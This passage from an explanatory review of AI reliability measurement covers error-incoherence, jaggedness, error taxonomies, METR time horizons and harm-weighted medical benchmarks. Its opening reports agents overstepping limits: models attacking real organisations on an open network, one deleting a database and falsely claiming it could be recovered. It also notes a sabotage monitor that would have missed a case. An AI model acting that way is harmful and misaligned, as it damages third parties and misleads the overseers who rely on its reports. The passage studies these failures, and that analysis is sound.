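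The best evidence for this comes from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When Anthropic added clearer signs of a real network to the original run, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a misread date had been the only problem, clearer evidence should have changed the model's behavior more.

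The setting was still a necessary cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and says that the safeguards in its released models would have blocked the three it first reported. Both claims come from the company that built the models, though METR is investigating independently. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

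Pai, a technology consultant, argues in the Financial Express that these incidents have the same cause as an everyday mistake, in which an AI assistant told him that a twelve-hour flight would take ten and a half hours. He thinks the model in both cases can't tell when its confidence is justified. That fits the flight time and perhaps the misread clock, but not Opus 4.7, which correctly identified a real company and attacked it anyway. The settings also differ, since Pai checked the flight time himself and nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

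### What makes the harm large

The harm an error does depends on whether anyone can undo it, whether anything checks it before it takes effect, how much the agent can access, and whether the person affected can detect it. The cases differ on all four.

| Case | Can it be undone? | Missing check | Access | Can the person affected detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited documents | Yes, if the user kept the original | Review between edits | The whole document | Often not without comparing versions |
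| Vending machine | Yes, by waiting for the delivery | A second look at the stock | Simulated money and email | Yes |
| Deleted database | Probably, from backups | Approval before deleting data | Live data that the work didn't require | The deletion, yes, but not the false claim about recovery |
| Test on an open network | Not fully, since private data was exposed | Confirmation that the network was closed | The open internet | Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing |

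Restricting access is the most dependable remedy, because it works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. It would have protected Lemkin's database and the three organisations. It can't protect a document that the model has to edit, so in that case the user needs to keep the original and compare the two versions.

People often delegate a task to save time or to make up for knowledge they lack, but checking the result takes both time and knowledge. Laban and colleagues point out that users may lack the expertise or time to review a model's changes. Pai adds that some companies are cutting the junior staff who used to catch obvious errors. He offers no figures, but if he is right, these companies are removing checks just as agents take on longer tasks.

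Automatic checks can replace some of this work if they don't rely on the model's own account. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its incidents. One, which checked the models' reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the network as simulated based on that reasoning.

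## Separating random mistakes from consistent ones

When a model gets a question wrong, asking again may produce the right answer or the same wrong one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is bias, the part that repeats on every attempt, and how much is variance, the part that changes between attempts.

The researchers wanted to know how very capable AI might fail. It could consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it could be what Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the team, calls a "hot mess", with no consistent goal. Mistakes on details can be divided the same way, into consistent ones and random ones that a second attempt could fix.

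### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is *y* and a model's answer on one attempt is *f*. If E[…] means the average over many attempts, then

E[(*f* − *y*)²] = (E[*f*] − *y*)² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²]

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, where the bias is how far the average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, or how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the truth is 10 and a model answers 11, 12 and 13, the squared bias is 4, the variance is about 0.67 and the total error is about 4.67.

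In statistics textbooks, the same formula averages over many models trained by one method with different random choices, and it has a third term for noise in the data. Hägele and colleagues instead average over repeated attempts by one trained model. They also assume that the answer key is perfect, so the third term is zero. A bad habit that a model picked up by chance in training therefore counts as bias under their definition, though it would be variance under the textbook one. Their definition suits users, who can ask a model again but can't retrain it.

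Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result ranges from 0, when every error repeats exactly, to 1, when all of the error is random variation.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer the same ten two-option questions ten times. Model X gets the same two questions wrong every time, while Model Y gets each question wrong on two of its ten attempts at it.

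| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Squared bias | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.32 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

For these figures, a right answer is written as (1, 0) and a wrong one as (0, 1). A wrong answer is off by 1 in both places, so its squared error is 2. Model X's answers never vary. Its squared error is 2 on two questions and 0 on the other eight, which averages 0.40.

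Model Y's average answer to each question is (0.8, 0.2). That is off by 0.2 in both places, so the squared bias is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The squared distance from the average is 0.08 for its right answers and 1.28 for its wrong ones, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32.

On a single two-option question, error-incoherence measured this way equals the share of right answers. The score is 0.99 for a model that is wrong once in a hundred attempts and 0.01 for one that is right once in a hundred. A model can therefore have a high score while making very few mistakes.

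### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

- For multiple-choice questions, they used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and up to 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times, with three attempts for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt.
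- For programming, they ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and counted how many of the automatic tests its code failed.
- For safety, they asked about matters such as being switched off, also 30 times each, and compared the answers with the ones developers would want.
- They also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

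The main multiple-choice results use a version of the formula based on logarithms instead of squares. The team reports similar patterns with both.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the model's median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

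That comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but attempts may still run longer because they have gone off course. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspects that a larger budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct errors. To check for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. They found no clear relationship with the consistency of errors on GPQA, but on MMLU, errors were less consistent when the models used the word more often.

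The results for model size are mixed. The team sorted questions into groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, variance fell faster than bias as size increased, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence tended to rise. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

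### Criticism of the ratio

The forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a ratio doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 but would hardly ever be wrong. The post also accuses the team of selective emphasis. Among the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, while the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise.

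One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. The term could also mean how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

Of the three kinds of evidence for the claim about size, only one measures actual language models, and its results are mixed. Error-incoherence clearly rose with capability in the other two, which supports the claim, but these are the very small models and a 2023 survey of opinions. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

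When Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, they found a more basic problem. The version based on logarithms counts practically all of a model's error on a question as variance if the model's most common answer is right, however rare the error is. A model that is right on eight attempts out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer on eight attempts out of nine scores 0.125. Over a whole set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

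An invented example shows how this can make a better model look worse. Two models answer ten questions ten times each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Other questions | 6, wrong on 2 attempts in 10 | 9, wrong on 1 attempt in 10 |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 52 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 12 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence (approximate) | 0.23 | 0.47 |

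The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because its persistent errors fell faster than its random ones. Squared error gives the same pattern, with error-incoherence rising from 0.18 to 0.43 if the questions have two options.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of MMLU: the spread of a model's answers, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the model's usual answer, and how often the model missed a question it usually got right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and they also fell on GPQA. The last measure is close to a direct count of slips, so larger models slip less often, even where slips make up a larger share of their errors.

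The two teams' results don't contradict each other, because Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the mix of random and consistent errors, not how often errors occur. Their ratio helps someone decide whether repeating a question is worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

The finding about longer reasoning holds up better. The ratio tends to rise with accuracy, but accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer reasoning, so the difference in accuracy should have lowered the ratio. Faulty answer keys might still explain part of the trend. A strong model's few errors on easy questions may include correct answers that were marked wrong, and these count as bias because the model gives them every time. Vendrow and colleagues found many faulty questions in older benchmarks, but faulty questions can't easily explain why longer attempts at the same question were less consistent.

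### Consistency in newer models

The leading models in these experiments date from 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun with the flagship models of 2026. Later studies measure consistency in other ways.

Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times each. Another model then grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. The questions were short and either had clear answers or involved high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. This was meant to rule out answers that varied harmlessly, because a question was ambiguous or the model had no preference.

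On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers to a question were compatible with each other for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The test does detect severe inconsistency. A version of GPT-4.1 retrained on insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways, while the original gave the same description every time.

These results don't cover long reasoning, since the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in most of the models that had it. Twenty attempts are also too few to detect rare slips reliably. If a model contradicts itself once in a hundred attempts, 20 attempts will miss it about 82% of the time.

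Long programming tasks show much more variation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), coding agents worked on unfamiliar code and attempted each task five times. Two leading models had similar shares of fully successful runs, but one was much more consistent than the other.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full marks | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full marks on all five runs | 15 | 9 |
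| Tasks with full marks at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Average standard deviation within a task | 7.3 points | 13.6 points |

Astra got full marks every time on 42% of the tasks it completed at least once, compared with 19% for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points within a task. Yet its overall benchmark score changed the least between runs, by about 0.4 points, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model will perform consistently on a given task.

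Evidence on the trend is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and that reasoning models improved less in reliability than in accuracy. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* is more encouraging. It reports that on tests of hacking, mathematics and command-line work, newer models' consistency improved more on harder tasks than on easier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more erratic on hard tasks as they improve, although it measures how often models succeed, not how they fail.

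### Repeating, voting and checking

Combining several attempts at a question, known as ensembling, reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

For Model Y, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.08 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.16. Averaging more attempts could not bring the error below the squared bias of 0.08, because the average answer would still put 20% on the wrong option.

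A majority vote can do better, because it drops the less common answer. With five attempts per question, Model Y's vote would be wrong about 6% of the time instead of 20%, while Model X would gain nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy, because it favours whichever answer is most common. If a model is right on 40% of attempts at a two-option question, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time.

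Someone who can check the answers needs only one right attempt, not a majority. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* suggests choosing Opus 5.5 in that case, because it completed more tasks in at least one attempt, and choosing Astra when a single attempt has to be right.

Repetition is less useful once an agent has started to act, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated to find the most common result. The agent could draw up several plans first and act only if they agree, but that would not stop a mistake that every plan shares.

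### Steady pedantry and the choice of target

If a model overstates minor faults every time, the error is bias. Suppose experts rate the severity of a missing graph label as 2 out of 10, and a model rates it 6, 7, 7, 8 and 7 on five attempts. The model's average is 7, so the squared bias is 25 and the variance is only 0.4. Error-incoherence is less than 0.02, and averaging a hundred more attempts would still give a rating of about 7. If the ratings were instead 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5, their average would be exactly 2, so averaging repeated attempts would correct the error.

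Reducing a steady bias requires changing how the model rates faults, for example by showing it how experts in the field rated similar ones. Inflating only the minor faults is worse than rating every fault five points too high, because minor faults can then rank alongside serious ones, while a uniform increase keeps their order the same. Asking several different models helps only if their biases differ, but AI reviewers make the same points as one another more often than human reviewers do.

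It is unclear whether pedantry is this consistent, because nobody seems to have published a test in which a model rates the same fault many times. Comparing lists of faults could be misleading, because a model that always names five might choose a different five each time from twenty equally trivial ones. The lists would vary even though the model was pedantic every time, and combining them would only produce a longer list of trivial faults.

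The result also depends on whose judgment counts as right. If another expert rated the missing label 6, the squared bias would fall from 25 to 1 and error-incoherence would rise to 0.29, even though the model's ratings were the same. This is a problem for measuring severity, because the experts in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about how significant a criticism was. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of automatic tests. Graham and colleagues' test does not need one, but a model that inflated the same fault every time would get a perfect score for consistency.

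Error-incoherence also doesn't measure harm, because every wrong option on a multiple-choice test counts the same. Suppose Model Y shows the same pattern of slips on nine harmless questions but always gets a tenth question, about a drug dose, wrong. Its error-incoherence is then about 0.51. If the wrong dose does a hundred times as much harm as any other mistake, perfect voting would remove almost two-thirds of the wrong answers but less than 2% of the harm.

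## Measuring uneven ability, kinds of error and rare severe failures

Error-incoherence measures how much a model's errors repeat. Researchers have separate measures for which tasks the model is bad at, what went wrong in its answers and how much harm followed. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an index of how unevenly a model performs relative to people. For each task *i*, they compare the model's score *x* with the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of human scores:

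*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

A *z* of 1 means the model scored one human standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues then clip the values, so that in their example anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, a task that hardly anyone can do could produce an enormous *z* and swamp all the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values over *N* tasks:

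*J* = √( Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² / *N* )

The worked example uses the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
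| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved most on the task where the older one was weak. Morris and colleagues say that two tasks can only illustrate the method, and they leave the measurement of real models to later research, so these figures don't show that Gemini became more even overall.

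The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom the paper treats as experts. Most adults would score close to zero on the same exam, and if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3. *J* would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index *J* of 0.47, because full marks give a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. This unevenness comes from the tests, since people's scores leave more room above the average on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1. A model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of zero. The index can also fall because a model got worse at its best subject, so it is meaningful only alongside the average *z*.

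Measuring uneven ability also requires choosing which tasks to test. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, and the jobs people give to AI. Psychologists' lists of abilities have only ten to twenty main categories, but a high score in one category may not predict useful work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 entries.

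For mistakes on details, the main weakness is that each *z* comes from an average score. A model that got 99% of sums right would look strong at arithmetic whether its remaining errors were in the last decimal place or made a drug dose ten times too large.

### Sorting errors by kind

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sort models' wrong answers by type of error in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the set of 17 categories it produced from 83 models and 35 datasets.

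A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, sorts the errors. It reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns each error to a category. To save computation, the researchers sampled about a tenth of the failures, or roughly 7,000.

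The table compares the most common categories across all the datasets with those on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks meant to test reasoning and expert knowledge.

| Kind of error | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted task | 11.5% | 6% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
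| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Wrong output format | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Counting error | 4.7% | 5% |

The first column probably averages across datasets, because the 947 logic errors from the three reasoning benchmarks alone make up more than 9.1% of the whole sample.

When asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the inactive ingredients. Most readers wouldn't mind, though someone with an allergy might. ErrorAtlas puts minor and serious omissions in the same "missing element" category because it records the kind of error and not its consequences.

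Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on the three reasoning benchmarks had little to do with reasoning and were mainly technical, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving something out. If so, a low score on a reasoning test is often a poor guide to a model's reasoning. But they don't list the categories that make up the 44%. The three kinds of error they name add up to about 35%, most of it computation errors.

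The computation category is also broader than it sounds, because it includes faulty derivations. In one example, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It answered 166 instead of 48. Its reasoning was wrong because it used a formula that holds only when the planes are in general position, which these weren't. It seems to have made a second mistake as well, because the formula gives 130 for nine planes. ErrorMap can't record both mistakes because it gives each answer only one label.

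Models differed in the errors they made. On one shared group of tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left out required content most often but made the fewest formatting errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku was prone to faulty logic and Mixtral 8x22B to miscalculation. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash by only 4.8% on average but made far fewer computation errors, which would matter to someone choosing between them for accounting. These models are now old, so these differences are of little use to a buyer in late 2026.

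### How reliable the labels are

The researchers' main check on the categories was easy to pass. They showed a second model each error with its assigned category and another category picked at random, and the model chose the assigned one 92% of the time. For a counting error, the random alternative might be "inappropriate refusal", which almost anyone could rule out.

As a harder check, the researchers reworded the instructions, labeled the same errors again, and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45 pairs the two labels shared an underlying idea, in 30 they differed only in how specific they were, and in 25 they described different errors. So a single label is weak evidence about what went wrong in a particular answer.

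Totals are more dependable. When the team rebuilt the categories with a larger sample and new instructions, 88% matched the originals. On MMLU-Pro, the method's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was close to one people had made by hand. With a smaller model and half the sample, however, the method recovered only about half of the original categories, mostly the common ones. It is therefore most likely to miss rare kinds of error.

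### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses the chosen rate.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, then the longest it had measured. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer 50% horizon therefore meant almost no progress for users who need an 80% success rate.

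The gap is also wider than it would be if the risk of failure per minute were constant. In that case, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

Many users need a success rate far above 80%, and the two published points allow a rough estimate of the horizons at higher rates. METR's curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount with each doubling of task length. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. These figures are unmeasured extrapolations, and a few mislabelled or broken tasks would be enough to make them far too pessimistic.

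In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to METR's chart mainly because it lacks data at 95% and 99% success rates. He was responding to the May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Some people feared that the model had broken the chart, since it solved nearly every task METR had prepared. Marcus answers that it did so only at the 50% level and that a higher threshold would leave plenty of room for improvement.

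The newer estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that it is easy to read too much into even the 80% figures, because very few of METR's tasks penalize a single error. METR acknowledges this difference from real work. An agent that deletes a file during a test can often restore it and still pass, so a time horizon is weak evidence of how well the agent would do when its first mistake can't be undone.

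Results from real work look less impressive than benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures on OpenAI's internal research tasks. The length of the internal tasks that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to forecast useful work. It is weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because people who come to trust a model may give it messier tasks of the same length.

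### Measuring an agent's reliability directly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores agents on consistency as well as accuracy. The Princeton researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the cleaned version of τ-bench, which has 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight.

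If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Occasional failures lower the score sharply, so an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is valuable only when combined with accuracy.

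The paper defines 12 measures, which cover consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, how well an agent's confidence matches its results, and safety. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Calibration improved clearly, and recent models broke fewer rules. Most models handled failing tools better than reworded requests.

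These results come from only one setup for running the agents on each benchmark, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken a rule. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

The Princeton researchers left safety out of the combined score so that good behaviour elsewhere couldn't hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one.

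Even this score can penalize an agent that is often careless and one that occasionally exposes a customer's private data equally, because it weights a serious violation only four times as heavily as a minor one. An agent that commits minor violations on 10% of tasks loses 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, and an agent that commits serious violations on 2.5% of tasks loses 0.025 × 1 = 0.025.

### Weighting errors by harm

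The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of 100. Model A makes only minor errors, on 5% of tasks, while Model B makes minor errors on 1% of tasks and severe errors on 0.1%. Model B ranks higher if all errors count equally, but with these weights its average error score is 0.11 per task, which is worse than Model A's 0.05.

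| | Accuracy | Loss from minor errors | Loss from severe errors | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95.0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 98.9% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Model B is much more accurate but does more than twice as much harm. The two models do equal harm if a severe error counts as 40 units of harm, so anyone comparing them has to decide whether the real harm is greater or less than that.

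The most developed attempt to put such weights on real advice comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with ten reworded or slightly altered versions of each. For every case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The advice should include actions rated 7 or more and leave out those rated 3 or less. The further a rating is from 5, the more harm an error would do, so leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission and recommending one rated 1 is a severe error of commission.

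One patient with advanced melanoma had suffered a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with extra medication.

Advice from 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, if a doctor had followed it exactly and done nothing else. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

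More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reader is less likely to notice than a strange recommendation. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it tested. Claude Opus, one of the six, was also the grader and received the lowest omission score, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

### How much to trust the harm scores

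NOHARM's main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for one vital action and ten that matter only mildly.

| Advice | Share of actions covered | Weighted share covered |
|---|---|---|
| All ten minor actions but not the vital one | 91% | 29% |
| Only the vital action | 9% | 71% |

Without weights, a thorough answer that missed the point would score well. But the weights aren't based on data about patient outcomes. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose one for which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The 2.9% to 24.6% range avoids this problem because it gives the unweighted share of cases with a severe error.

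The physicians also agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but this overstates their agreement because it counts any three ratings within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. To compensate, the researchers called an error severe only if all three physicians did. This rule keeps doubtful cases out of the severe group, but it also excludes any truly severe errors that only two physicians rated as severe.

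The automatic grader has the opposite effect because it was strict, often marking an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Even so, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe performance on selected cases, not harm in real clinics.

Expert ratings are expensive, which limits how many new questions such a benchmark can cover. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models to grade harm instead. This would be much cheaper, but if the models misjudge severity in the same way, adding more of them won't correct the error.

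Severity scores are more useful when researchers also repeat the runs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models notes in which a clinician's faulty reasoning pointed to harmful next steps, and graded those steps by severity, up to death. In ten of the models, none of the potentially fatal steps recurred consistently, so keeping only the recommendations that appeared in most runs would have removed them all. In the other 11, at least one would have remained, so those models need a different safeguard. An average harm score would not have shown which models they were.

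### What a clean test record can show

A severe error that happens once in a thousand tasks may never appear in a test. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

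| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 requests a day would fail 100 times a day. A test of 300 runs would miss Model B's severe errors, which occur in 0.1% of runs, about three times out of four. In those tests, Model B would look better than Model A on every measure.

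The rule assumes independent runs, and runs of the same task are not independent. The 26 τ-bench tasks, each run five times, make 130 runs. If none of them contained a given violation, the rule would give an upper limit of about 2.3% on its rate. But if the task entirely determines whether the violation occurs, the researchers have only 26 independent observations, and the limit is about 11%.

The same problem affects NOHARM. Its 1,100 items are versions of 100 cases, and a model's results on versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per case and *ρ* is the correlation. With 11 versions per case, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. A model that never failed on them could still have a true failure rate as high as roughly 2%,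 compared with 0.3% if every item were independent. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error by resampling whole cases.

The runs also have to resemble real use. KataGo's years of ordinary games put no useful upper limit on how often it would lose to an opponent looking for a weakness. A new version of a model poses a milder form of the same problem, because any clean record comes from runs of the earlier version.

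Some industries require more reliability than testing can demonstrate. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also rely on knowing how the parts fail and on limiting the damage a failure can do. Nobody understands language models well enough to predict how they will fail with much confidence, so it matters more to limit the damage by restricting their access and keeping backups.

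Testers can learn more from a limited number of runs by concentrating on dangerous tasks. Suppose a model can do severe harm only when it calculates drug doses, and dose questions make up 2% of its use. If it answers 300 varied dose questions without a severe failure, the upper bound on its rate of severe failure is about 1% for those questions and about 0.02% across all use. Reaching the same bound with randomly chosen questions would take about 15,000 runs. This approach requires testers to know which tasks are dangerous, and they may miss an error that begins with an unexpected detail in some other task.

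### When the worst case matters most

Whether to judge a model by its rare failures depends on the job. As Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* (2026), a model's best case matters more when one success is enough and checking takes little effort, as in the search for a proof. But if a model works across many situations and one mistake can cause irreversible harm, its worst case matters more.

When one success is enough, a model that finds a proof on 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of finding at least one in ten tries, and the failed attempts waste only time. But when one error can be catastrophic, each extra task adds to the risk. Some jobs need both high ability and reliability. A self-driving car is safer if it perceives more than a person does, but it also has to avoid mistakes that no person would make.

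Coey also warns against judging progress by the worst case. If a model's abilities are very uneven, by the time its weakest skill reaches the human level, its average and best skills will be far above that level. Someone who waits for the last silly mistake to disappear will notice very late how capable the model has become. This is a good argument about forecasting, but it doesn't justify a hospital accepting a model that is brilliant on average and occasionally gives a fatal dose.

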